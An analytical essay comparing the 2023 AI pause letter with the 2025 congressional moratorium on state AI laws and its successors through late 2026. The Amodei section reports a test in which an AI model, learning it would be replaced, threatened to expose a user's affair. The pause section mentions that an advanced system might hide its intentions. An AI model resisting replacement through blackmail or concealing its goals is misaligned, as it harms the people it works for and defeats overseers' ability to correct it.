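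On 3 June, 260 state lawmakers joined the opposition in a letter to Congress. MacKenzie counts 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, from all 50 states, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. Advocacy groups that opposed the moratorium organized the letter, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, and the signatories were only about 3.5% of the country's state legislators. The letter is therefore good evidence of bipartisan opposition, but weak evidence that most state legislators opposed the moratorium.

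The lawmakers wrote that the moratorium would "cut short democratic discussion of AI policy in the states". This objection does not depend on whether any particular state law is good. A legislator who had voted against every AI bill so far could still sign, because she might want to vote for the next one and see her state enforce it.

Supporters such as Obernolte replied that Congress was responsible for interstate commerce, and Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, said that AI "doesn't understand state borders", as MarketBeat reported. But even if Congress was entitled to take the power to regulate AI away from the states, doing so would still change who held it.

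Some opponents doubted that Congress had the right to impose the moratorium. Brandon Guffey, the South Carolina Republican who led the lawmakers' letter, asked whether it was "really constitutional". In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) argues that the moratorium strained the limits of preemption because it would have blocked state AI laws whether or not they conflicted with any federal law. He sees problems under the Tenth Amendment and the anti-commandeering doctrine, which stops Congress from giving orders to state governments.

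Courts would probably have upheld the moratorium anyway. In 2018 the Supreme Court used the anti-commandeering doctrine to strike down a federal law that kept states from legalizing sports betting. But in the same decision, the Court explained that Congress could stop states from regulating airline fares, as it had in 1978, because the 1978 law in effect gives airlines a right to set their own. AI companies could have claimed a similar right under the moratorium.

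Supporters' better reply was that large states such as California already set rules for the whole country. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) describes the complaint that this binds people who have no vote in those states. Vice President JD Vance made a partisan version of this argument. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) reports that he wanted preemption so that "progressive" states would not control AI's future.

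This argument uses the opponents' own principle against them, since a state that should govern itself should not be governed by California. It works best for rules on how companies build AI models, because people in every state use the same models. It is much weaker for rules on how people use AI locally. Cantwell points out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis have banned using AI systems to set rents. Those bans do not apply to a landlord in Boise. The moratorium would have blocked both kinds of rule, and it would have freed Idaho from California's AI laws only by stopping Idaho from enforcing its own.

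### Protections people already had

Portland, Oregon, bars private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants, with a few exceptions. Hung opens with this ordinance to show what the moratorium threatened. Because the ordinance deals specifically with a form of AI, Portland would probably have had to stop enforcing it, and shops could then have started scanning customers' faces.

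California's House Democrats gave another example in a letter published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025). California law requires medical providers to disclose when they use AI to communicate with patients. Under the moratorium, a patient might not have known whether a nurse or a chatbot had answered her question.

Cantwell also listed 17 states whose privacy laws let people opt out of profiling, companies' use of software to predict things like a person's health or finances. Tom Kemp, the head of California's privacy agency, said the moratorium "actually reduces rights that people currently have" (quoted in IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*).

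Supporters did not really deny this. Frazier and Thierer wrote that a moratorium would not limit "existing legal or regulatory safeguards", but in the same guide they accepted that it could block the AI-specific parts of state privacy laws. Both statements can be true only if AI-specific rules do not count as safeguards. They argued more convincingly that most of a typical privacy law would have survived, and Cantwell agreed. A Californian could still have seen and deleted the data a company held about her, but she might have lost the right to stop the company from using it to profile her.

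This argument does not fit some of the laws on the objectors' lists. California's law on disclosing training data, for example, was not due to take effect until January 2026, so suspending it in July 2025 would not have reduced the protection people already had. Anyone who objected to losing that law was therefore defending the states' authority or the trend in state lawmaking.

### Would AI companies have had "total immunity"?

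Senate Democrats went much further than Kemp, claiming in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* that the moratorium would shield AI companies "from all accountability under state law". Their first example is someone who directs a self-driving car to go 90 miles an hour through a school zone and would supposedly be immune from the state's speeding laws. They also mention wrongful deaths, predatory loans and AI systems that practice medicine without a license.

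The moratorium made an exception for generally applicable laws, but the Democrats argued that the exception saved "nothing" because it depended on a comparison with non-AI systems that did a similar job. They said no such systems existed, partly because AI usually replaces a person, and partly because the bill defined AI so broadly that any comparable software would count as AI too.

This was a flaw in the drafting, and it mattered most for laws written with people in mind. States license doctors, so a company whose chatbot diagnosed patients could have argued that no comparable system needed a license. But the Democrats were almost certainly wrong about the speed limit. Ordinary cruise control, which few judges would call AI, also holds a car at a chosen speed, and a driver who speeds while using it gets a ticket. To block a speed limit, a court would also have had to decide that the limit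 "regulates" AI, and courts are reluctant to read an exception in a way that leaves it with no effect. Even where a company was immune from state law, federal law would still have applied, so a bank whose software turned away Black applicants would have faced federal discrimination law.

Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the same committee, was more careful in her own summary. She accepted that states could still enforce criminal laws against deepfakes, and said only that the moratorium "could" preempt Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Her summary differs from the immunity memo partly because the memo reproduces the House committee's early text, which had no exception for criminal penalties. The memo's origins may also help explain the difference. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* credits one of the memo's main passages, almost word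 for word, to the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, who had an obvious reason to focus on lawsuits that people might no longer be able to bring.

The Senate's version made the Democrats' warning more plausible. In *The AI Moratorium Could Gut State Tax Revenues*, Brody (2025) noticed that a state law could now escape the moratorium only if it both reduced burdens on technology and was generally applicable. Hardly any law meets both conditions. On 25 June, after Brody's article came out, Cruz's office put the word "or" between them, which seems to have exempted ordinary laws.

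Four days later, the Blackburn compromise made their position uncertain again by adding a condition about "undue or disproportionate" burdens. Arnold and Bullock thought this condition might bring laws on facial recognition and data protection under the moratorium. Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law, which led to a $650 million settlement with Facebook, could have been one of them.

Obernolte cited the exception for general laws and called the attorneys general's consumer protection argument "spurious". He was probably right about the drafters' intent. But for a time, whether ordinary state law survived under the Senate's text depended on a missing "or", so opponents had good reason to distrust the wording.

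About 140 organizations also used the phrase "total immunity" in a letter of 19 May, the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). Their better argument was that general laws might survive the moratorium and still be nearly impossible to enforce. Colorado's AI Act, for example, makes companies look for discrimination that a rejected applicant could easily miss because she sees only her own case. The moratorium would have blocked most such rules.

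### No federal rules in place

Dario Amodei objected to the moratorium for a different reason in a New York Times article on 5 June 2025, described in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He called its motives "understandable" and accepted that inconsistent state laws could be a burden. But he thought that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". He wrote that without a federal plan, the moratorium would bring "the worst of both worlds", because states could not act and there would be no national policy to fall back on.

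Amodei described a test in which Anthropic's newest model learned from a user's emails that he planned to replace it. The model threatened to reveal his affair unless he changed his mind. Anthropic had published such results voluntarily, and Amodei wanted a federal law that would make AI developers publish their testing policies and explain how they dealt with the risks they found. He thought states could pass narrow transparency laws in the meantime, which a national standard would replace once Congress had set one.

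No state yet had a law like this for the most advanced models, and Amodei did not want states to keep the power permanently. He worried that lawmaking would stall while AI development continued, the same gap Tegmark had wanted the 2023 pause to close. If Amodei was right about the speed of AI, the five-year compromise would not have helped much, because it would still have lasted more than twice as long as his two-year estimate.

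Some people suspected Anthropic of favoring regulation because it would hurt smaller rivals. Amodei later answered that the California transparency law his company supported exempts any developer with annual revenue under $500 million. He also repeated that he preferred one federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, but said the moratorium would have blocked state action "without offering a federal alternative".

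The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, made the argument more bluntly in *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025), complaining that AI was developing with "practically zero guardrails". Jason Van Beek, its chief government affairs officer, said that under the moratorium a nail salon in Washington "would have more rules to follow than the AI companies". He had a point if he meant industry-specific rules, since nail salons need licenses and nobody needs one to release an AI model. But the claim is surely wrong if it includes all the laws that apply, because AI companies also have to obey laws on fraud, employment, copyright and much else.

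Congress did pass the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It bans sharing intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Guffey had campaigned for it. But the act deals with one kind of harm, and the moratorium would also have covered state rules on hiring, housing and medicine. DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) notes that it is uncommon for Congress to preempt state laws on a subject when it has no law of its own.

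Besides the internet laws of the 1990s, supporters could point to the airline law of 1978. Frazier and Thierer cite it as a success because Congress freed airlines from state control of fares and routes while deregulating the industry. But federal officials continued to regulate aircraft safety, and nobody had an equivalent role for AI.

Existing federal law covers some misuse of AI. But Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told a House hearing that traditional consumer protection could not deal with every AI harm. She cited, among other privacy risks, Amazon's indefinite storage of children's voice recordings, which the company had defended as useful for developing AI. Federal agencies had already taken action against Amazon and reached a settlement, which makes this an odd example. However, they relied on a law Congress wrote specifically to protect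 children's privacy online, so the case supports having specific rules as well as using old ones.

Obernolte hoped the moratorium would not have to last the full ten years, presumably because Congress would pass its own law sooner. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, thought it would give Congress even less reason to act. Congress had still passed no significant AI legislation by March 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), although 38 states had adopted AI laws in 2025 alone. That record makes a long gap without federal rules look likely, but it does not quite refute Rinehart's view that Congress avoided hard decisions because it could leave them to the states.

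### Why Republicans and Democrats both objected

The moratorium was so broad that it threatened something almost every political group cared about. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the conservative Institute for Family Studies on deepfake pornography, the Teamsters union on workers, and the National Fair Housing Alliance on consumers who would have "no recourse". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wanted states to be able to restrain large technology companies, and Blackburn feared that they would exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, wanted the United States to beat China at AI but thought the country would fail if it sacrificed its people's health and safety.

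The moratorium's opponents would have struggled to write an AI law together, but to oppose the moratorium they only had to agree that states should stay free to make their own choices. A Republican in Texas and a Democrat in California could both want that while planning to pass very different laws. The organizations behind the letter of 19 May wrote that they were "united" on the moratorium, while admitting that they would disagree about other parts of H.R. 1.

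They were less united about what should happen instead. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, was open to preempting some state laws if Congress passed a federal framework at the same time. Colorado's Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser, took a similar position in a later letter, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*. He wrote that strong federal rules should preempt state ones in most areas, as long as state attorneys general could enforce them, and he criticized the costs of Colorado's own AI Act. Kemp, by contrast, wanted high federal standards that states could exceed.

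Most of the opposition has lasted so far. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general opposed a new federal ban on state AI laws, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (2025). *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from State Senator Michael Moore's office, reports that 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three years of preemption that Obernolte and Trahan proposed in June 2026. That is about a fifth fewer legislators than in 2025, though the drop may only reflect a difference in the organizers' effort. Trahan had changed sides, but her views had not changed very much. In 2025 she already thought that a patchwork of state laws was bad for businesses and consumers, and the 2026 draft included the federal rules that the moratorium had lacked.

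## Do temporary moratoria end when promised?

Supporters of both moratoria said the halt would be temporary, and opponents of both doubted it. That promise is more reliable if the halt ends automatically. The state-law moratorium was clearer on this point because it would have expired in July 2035 unless Congress passed another law to extend it. The pause letter set a minimum of six months but no clear test for ending the halt, so its supporters could have disagreed in September 2023 about whether training should resume.

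### Would anyone be able to end a pause?

Matthew Barnett, who wrote against a long pause in the 2023 online debate, saw a 10–50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no predictable end date. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, but he worried that it might turn into a long one.

Barnett's main reason was the burden of proof. Governments that stop AI development because it might be dangerous will presumably want to know that it is safe before they let it restart. But an advanced system might hide its intentions even under close examination. Barnett did not think developers could meet a strict standard of proof in six months, and he doubted they could in decades unless researchers became far better at understanding what happens inside a model. The pause would then continue without anyone having decided to make it permanent.

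He expected the hardware overhang to make this worse. Governments that fear a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends may extend it, which would make the eventual jump larger. A pause would also attract supporters with other motives, such as protecting their jobs, and they might want to keep it even after researchers had solved the safety problem.

David Manheim replied that a pause doesn't have to end all at once. Experts could clear particular kinds of AI as they found them safe, much as a ban on testing nuclear weapons leaves laboratories free to study nuclear power. He was content for strict limits on dangerous systems to last forever. This approach works well for narrow systems, such as one that reads X-rays, where deception isn't a concern, but less well for the most advanced general systems, which Barnett thought nobody could clear.

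Another commenter thought competition would end a pause fairly soon, because AI development would spread to the countries with the loosest rules and other governments would feel pressure to resume to keep up. Barnett answered that he had called an endless pause plausible, not very likely.

His own figures partly support the commenter. He estimated that developers might eventually train human-level AI with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023, and that the price of computing halves every two to three years. If an international agreement made computing hardware eleven times as expensive, three and a half halvings would cancel out the increase in roughly seven to ten years. Better algorithms would shorten that time. In image recognition, the computing power needed for a given result had been halving about every nine months.

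Barnett concluded that a lasting pause would probably need a world government and very intrusive surveillance. The same numbers are also a reason to expect a pause to collapse. He recognized this, and said that his argument could be about either the feasibility of a long pause or the harm of attempting one. The two fears are compatible, since a pause could last for years before cheap hardware ended it. Together, they make a pause of ten or twenty years more plausible than a permanent one.

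Some people would have accepted a pause that outlasted its promised end. One reader thought decades of delay would be worthwhile for even a 20% chance of becoming 80% sure that AI was safe. A longer pause than promised is a fairly minor problem for someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone.

### Ending on time but too late

Even if the ten-year halt on state AI laws had ended on schedule, states could have regained their power to regulate too late. If Dario Amodei's two-year estimate was right, they would have needed that power most long before then.

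Ten years is a long time in AI. If Congress had barred states in July 2015 from enforcing any AI laws for ten years, the moratorium would have started before OpenAI existed and ended more than two and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. States would have had no enforceable AI laws while hundreds of millions of people started using ChatGPT.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation had a related worry about the June 2026 draft, even though its preemption was much shorter, at three years. Roll Call reported that he called it a "generational mistake" that would prevent states from dealing with new harms "in an era of fast-moving technology".

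This objection is harder to answer than Barnett's. His depends on officials extending a pause they could have ended, so supporters can reply with a firm end date. But a firm end date does not help a state that loses the years when its laws would have mattered. Supporters' best answer was that Congress would act in the meantime, but the House text did not require it to.

### Five earlier moratoria

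Both campaigns cited precedents. When asked whether anything like the pause had been done before, the Future of Life Institute pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms). Barnett cited Germany's nuclear moratorium as a warning. Frazier and Thierer cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act, and Thierer's "learning period" shares its name with a long halt on safety rules for commercial spaceflight.

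| Moratorium | Start | Planned end | Actual end | What ended or extended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | No date; until scientists understood or could contain the hazards | February 1975 for most of them | The Asilomar conference agreed on safety rules; US government guidelines followed in June 1976 |
| US funding for some gain-of-function research | October 2014 | No date; until the government adopted a new policy | December 2017 | The government began reviewing risky projects one by one |
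| State taxes on internet access and discriminatory taxes on online commerce | October 1998 | October 2001 | None | Congress renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in February 2016 |
| US safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft | December 2004 | December 2012 | None yet; now due in January 2028 | Congress extended it repeatedly |
| Operation of Germany's seven oldest nuclear reactors | March 2011 | June 2011 | None; the reactors never restarted | Parliament voted to phase out nuclear power, and the country's last reactors closed in April 2023 |

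Asilomar suits the institute's argument well. In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments because they might create dangerous microbes that could spread. Seven months later, researchers met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced most of the halt with rules, although they had not proved that the experiments were safe. The rules sorted experiments by likely danger, required stronger containment for the riskier ones and still banned a few.

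The gain-of-function pause ended in a similar way. It covered work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and the government lifted it once officials had a process for reviewing such projects, although nobody had shown that the research was harmless. In both cases, officials and scientists settled for precautions they considered good enough, which counts against the idea that a pause must continue until someone proves safety.

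Barnett put these two among the moratoria that ended quickly, although the gain-of-function pause lasted 38 months, more than six times the six-month minimum in the pause letter. In May 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again.

The Fukushima disaster and long-standing public opposition probably did more to close the reactors in Barnett's German example, much more than any tendency of short halts to become permanent. After the disaster in March 2011, Angela Merkel's government shut the oldest reactors for three months, and they never reopened. But Germany had already decided around 2000 to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel's coalition had given the reactors extra years only in late 2010. The moratorium suspended that extension, and the country then returned to something like its earlier plan.

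Barnett also listed the 1958 halt on nuclear tests among the temporary moratoria that turned into lasting bans, because a 1963 treaty banned all tests except those underground. But the Soviet Union started testing again in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks, so governments had to negotiate the treaty after the moratorium had collapsed. This history is at least as consistent with the view that competition breaks pauses as it is with Barnett's view.

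The precedents for halting regulation are less favorable to supporters of the state-law moratorium. The Internet Tax Freedom Act is the closest match to H.R. 1, because it was a temporary federal limit on state power that gave policymakers time to study a new technology. The commission it set up to study internet taxes reported in 2000 without the two-thirds majority needed for formal recommendations, and Congress kept renewing the three-year ban anyway. Congress also revived the ban after it lapsed twice, once for over a year, and eventually made it permanent.

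That act was gentler on states than H.R. 1 would have been. States that already taxed internet access in 1998 could generally keep doing so, and the last of these exceptions ended only in June 2020. The 2025 House text had no such exception for existing AI laws.

Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration for eight years from regulating the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft, except after a serious accident or a near miss. It wanted companies to fly first so that regulators could base rules on experience. By the end of 2012, no company had carried a paying passenger on a US-licensed spaceflight. This lack of experience was a reasonable ground for the first extension, but it would have been a poor one for AI, which enormous numbers of people already used in 2025.

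Whether a moratorium ends on time seems to depend a lot on who wants it to end. The biologists of 1974 were holding back their own work, so they had good reason to find acceptable rules quickly. Internet providers and space companies gained from the halts on regulation and could ask Congress to renew them, often as small parts of bills that Congress had to pass anyway. An AI pause would have restrained rich companies that would probably have pushed to resume training, although the German reactor owners also wanted to restart and lost to public opinion. Under the state-law moratorium, the same rich companies would have had a reason to ask for more time in 2035, so the end date in H.R. 1 was a weaker guarantee than it appeared. But renewal might have been much harder to win than it was for the internet moratorium, because few voters want to pay more for internet access, while many want protection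 from AI.

Five cases are too few to show that moratoria tied to a condition end more reliably than those with a fixed date. All three with a fixed end date outlasted it, while the two that depended on a condition ended. The US government's halt on deepwater drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill doesn't fit this pattern. It was due to last until 30 November, but the government lifted it on 12 October, seven weeks early. Even if the five cases were a random sample, three overruns would be compatible with a true overrun rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They are far from random, because people arguing about AI chose most of them to make a point.

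### From six months to no date

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organized a new appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, without the 2023 letter's six-month limit. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

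This is close to the indefinite moratorium that Holly Elmore wanted in 2023. It also matches Barnett's description of a pause with no predictable end, so his objection applies to it more directly than to the original letter. The statement does at least make clear that the prohibition continues if time passes and nobody knows whether AI is safe.

The condition about scientists is somewhat easier to meet than a requirement of proof, since researchers can broadly agree that a risk is acceptable without proving it is zero. But the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether they agree. Barnett complains about people with other motives, but under the condition about public support, voters who refused to lift the prohibition because they feared for their jobs would be using a power the statement was written to give them.

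The institute had also narrowed what it wanted to stop. The 2023 letter would have halted the next generation of models, while the 2025 statement allows models well beyond GPT-4 as long as they fall short of superintelligence. Under the statement, a company could keep improving a medical chatbot for years, but it would have trouble knowing when to stop because there is no agreed test for whether a model in training is about to become superintelligent.

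### Preemption without a moratorium

The failed Blackburn–Cruz deal would have shortened the state-law moratorium from ten years to five. Supporters soon tried again. Jung recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". Quinlan found that Republican lawmakers were circulating language that month, but it did not get through Congress, and Republican leaders left it out of the annual defense bill in December.

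Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose some federal broadband money, much as Cruz had tried to arrange through Congress. The order has no end date and lasts until a president withdraws it.

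Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right that an executive order cannot do what H.R. 1 would have done. If a state keeps enforcing its AI law, the federal government has to persuade a court to stop it or hope that the state stops enforcing the law to avoid losing money.

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted, even though Congress had never said so. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power.

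By then Colorado had rewritten its act. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original, but Governor Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices to the public, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure may therefore have achieved in Colorado some of what the moratorium would have. It is hard to tell how much, because Polis had wanted to change the original act since the day he signed it.

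Some opponents of the moratorium also wanted a national law. Marsha Blackburn, who had led the effort to remove the moratorium, later proposed "one federal rulebook for AI". According to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, her framework would give developers a duty of care toward children under 17 and let people sue over harm to children.

### Federal duties in return for preemption

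The June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, cut the preemption to three years. It was also much narrower than the 2025 version and would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. An Illinois employer would still have had to tell applicants that AI was evaluating their interviews. California would have lost its law on disclosing training data, according to a document from Trahan's office.

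In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had a federal duty to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or injury of more than 50 people. They could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) adds that they would have had to report serious safety incidents to a federal center, which would have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

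Some safety groups still thought states were giving up too much. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". This is a better test than the number of years. A state loses little in three years if federal law protects its residents equally well, but could otherwise lose a great deal.

Obernolte introduced a successor in July, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Its preemption has no end date but covers only three subjects: what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how they manage them, and reports of safety incidents. States could keep their general laws, rules for people and companies that use AI, and laws protecting children. Within the three subjects, the bill restricts states more than H.R. 1 did, because they could not "adopt" new duties for developers,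 whereas the 2025 House text only stopped them from enforcing their laws.

The bill blocks "new substantive obligations". The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains that the bill is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois on the safety of the most advanced models, although the word "new" might suggest that it leaves existing state laws alone.

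Dropping the end date makes some sense once there are federal rules. In 2025, supporters had presented the moratorium as time for Congress to write a law, and after it does, a permanent division of federal and state responsibilities is more natural than a temporary halt. The pause campaign had moved in a similar direction, from a short halt on a broad class of models to an open-ended ban on a narrower one.

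The *FRONTIER Act* also contains a small version of the 2023 pause. The secretary of commerce could stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using an advanced model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would work in stages:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent.
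2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. At the hearing, the secretary has to show that there is adequate evidence for the order.
3. If the evidence holds up, the secretary can issue a final order for 90 days, with written findings.
4. The secretary can renew the order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

Each order must also state what would end it, and the secretary must lift it once the danger has passed. These rules reverse the default Barnett worried about, because the halt ends unless the government keeps justifying it, and the company does not have to prove that its model is safe. The bill sets no limit on renewals, so a halt could still last a very long time, but keeping a model stopped for ten years would require about forty new findings.

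Supporters of the pause letter would probably find this too weak. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, the secretary may be unable to show an imminent risk, and the company can carry on. The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

### After the November 2026 midterms

Congress has not passed the *FRONTIER Act*, so no federal statute imposes a general halt on state AI laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 23 July and sent to House committees. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. The executive order remains in force, but at the end of November it was still unclear whether a court would rule in the government's lawsuits before Congress acted.

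Klaassen, Klonick and Smith report in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that Democrats won the midterms and are due to control both chambers from January. They expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but think a federal standard is possible. Trahan wants faster action, arguing in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed limits on AI and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them.

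She has also changed the kind of preemption she wants. A summary she released on 19 November calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum. If federal law required an outside audit every year and California required one every six months, California could keep its rule, while the federal rule would apply in states with a weaker rule or none. This would answer Carson's complaint that the June draft turned a floor into a ceiling, but it would do much less for companies that want to follow the same rules everywhere.

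Technology companies are still asking for a broad halt on state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes an industry campaign that continues after defeats over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut. The campaign's chances of getting such a halt from the new Congress look poor.

Trump can still veto whatever Democrats pass, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the veto threat to favor a light-touch law, since the administration dislikes heavy regulation. If Congress and the president can't agree, states will remain free to enforce their AI laws unless a court stops them.

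## Can one principle favour one moratorium and reject the other?

The pause letter and the state-law moratorium both proposed temporarily halting one activity while another continued, but they are much less alike in their details. The 2025 entries in this table describe the House text, because the Senate's versions kept changing.

| | Pause letter, 2023 | State-law moratorium, 2025 | Does the mirror hold? |
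|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Enforcement of most state and local laws that regulate AI | Yes, roughly. Each would have frozen what the other left free |
| Who has to stop | All AI labs | US states and localities | No. One concerns companies and the other governments |
| Voluntary or compelled | Voluntary, with a government moratorium if labs did not stop quickly | Compelled by federal law | Only if governments had used the fallback |
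| Length | At least six months | Ten years | No. Ten years is 20 times as long |
| Effect on what already exists | None. Companies could keep selling GPT-4 and older models | States could no longer enforce most of the AI laws they had passed | No |
| Work required meanwhile | Labs and outside experts write safety protocols, and developers help governments build up regulation | None, though supporters hoped Congress would write a national law | No |

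The two proposals differ most clearly in how they treated what already existed. A pause modelled on the House text would have bound every lab by law for ten years and switched off GPT-4. A state-law moratorium modelled on the pause letter would have asked legislatures to wait six months before passing any AI law stricter than Colorado's, and would have left Colorado's law in place. A request that mild would probably not have led 40 attorneys general to write to Congress.

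Because of these differences, people can support one moratorium and oppose the other for mundane reasons, such as thinking that six months is short and ten years is long. To find out whether a principle separates the two, it helps to imagine both as equally long and legally binding.

### Ng and the Future of Life Institute

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded Landing AI, opposed the pause and supported the state-law moratorium. He called the pause "a terrible idea" (Fortune, 2023). He then argued against it in an online discussion with Meta's Yann LeCun, which VentureBeat covered, and in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, an April 2023 letter in his newsletter.

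Ng thought the Future of Life Institute had exaggerated how much harm AI could do. He thought a pause was unworkable unless governments intervened, and that their intervention would do even more damage to competition and innovation. He expected a pause to delay useful products and achieve little, because six months is a small part of a "decades-long journey toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He accepted that AI had problems, including bias, job losses and concentration of power, but thought that talk of runaway AI distracted people from them.

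Andrew Ng was disappointed that Congress dropped the state-law moratorium in 2025. His argument in *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025) is mostly about lobbying. In his view, companies can say almost anything about the benefits or dangers of a new technology because journalists can't yet check their claims. Some companies exaggerate the dangers so that regulators will pass laws that hold back their competitors, especially open-source developers. Ng expected regulators to eventually learn enough to see through this, and he wanted a moratorium to prevent bad laws until then.

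He supported some AI laws, including bans on deepfake pornography made without consent and on misleading marketing, and mainly opposed laws that regulate the technology instead of its uses. He compared SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, to holding the maker of a hammer liable for what somebody does with it. He also conceded that a ten-year moratorium on all state AI laws was perhaps "a step too far". He thought a two-year moratorium on only the most problematic proposals might have had a better chance.

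Ng's examples of regulators learning weaken his case for a moratorium, because those regulators learned without one. Texas lawmakers cut back their AI bill substantially before the governor signed it in June 2025. European officials relaxed parts of the AI Act after passing it. In both places, people found the faults in their rules by drafting and debating them. Ng could answer that regulators don't always learn in time, since New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, which he thought would hamper open-source developers without making anyone safer.

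Ng believed that people were overestimating the dangers of AI, so he could consistently reject a halt to training that would give safety researchers time and support a halt to state laws that would give regulators time. If he was right, there was little reason to stop training while researchers studied those dangers, and good reason to stop legislatures from acting on them.

The Future of Life Institute took the opposite pair of positions because it made the opposite prediction. Its president, Max Tegmark, said in June 2025 that people were much closer to working out how to build superintelligence than how to control it, according to the institute's newsletter. Anyone who believes that has reason to want both slower AI development and faster lawmaking. In late 2025, the institute used one newsletter issue, *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again*, to ask readers to tell their representatives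 to oppose preemption and to sign the statement against superintelligence, which already had more than 120,000 signatures.

Several people who signed the pause letter also opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. One of them, Gary Marcus, wrote *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees* with Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland. They argued that Congress had done almost nothing about AI and should not restrict the states, "the only actors currently positioned to lead" (Hester and Marcus, 2025). That November, Marcus (2025) called the moratorium "a terrible idea", the same phrase Ng had used about the pause.

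Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also signed the letter. Two days before the letter's date, his organization had asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI and suspend sales of large language models, as Murray reported for the University of California. The suspension would have applied to products already on the market, which the pause did not cover. In *Proposed Moratorium on US State AI Laws is Short-Sighted and Ill-Conceived*, Rotenberg, Hickok and Randolph (2025) complained that Congress would be "freezing action while the tech industry continues to advance".

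Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology signed the 2023 pause letter. The center's Pete Furlong told PolitiFact (2025) that the state-law moratorium would stop states from dealing with harms "that we're not even aware of yet".

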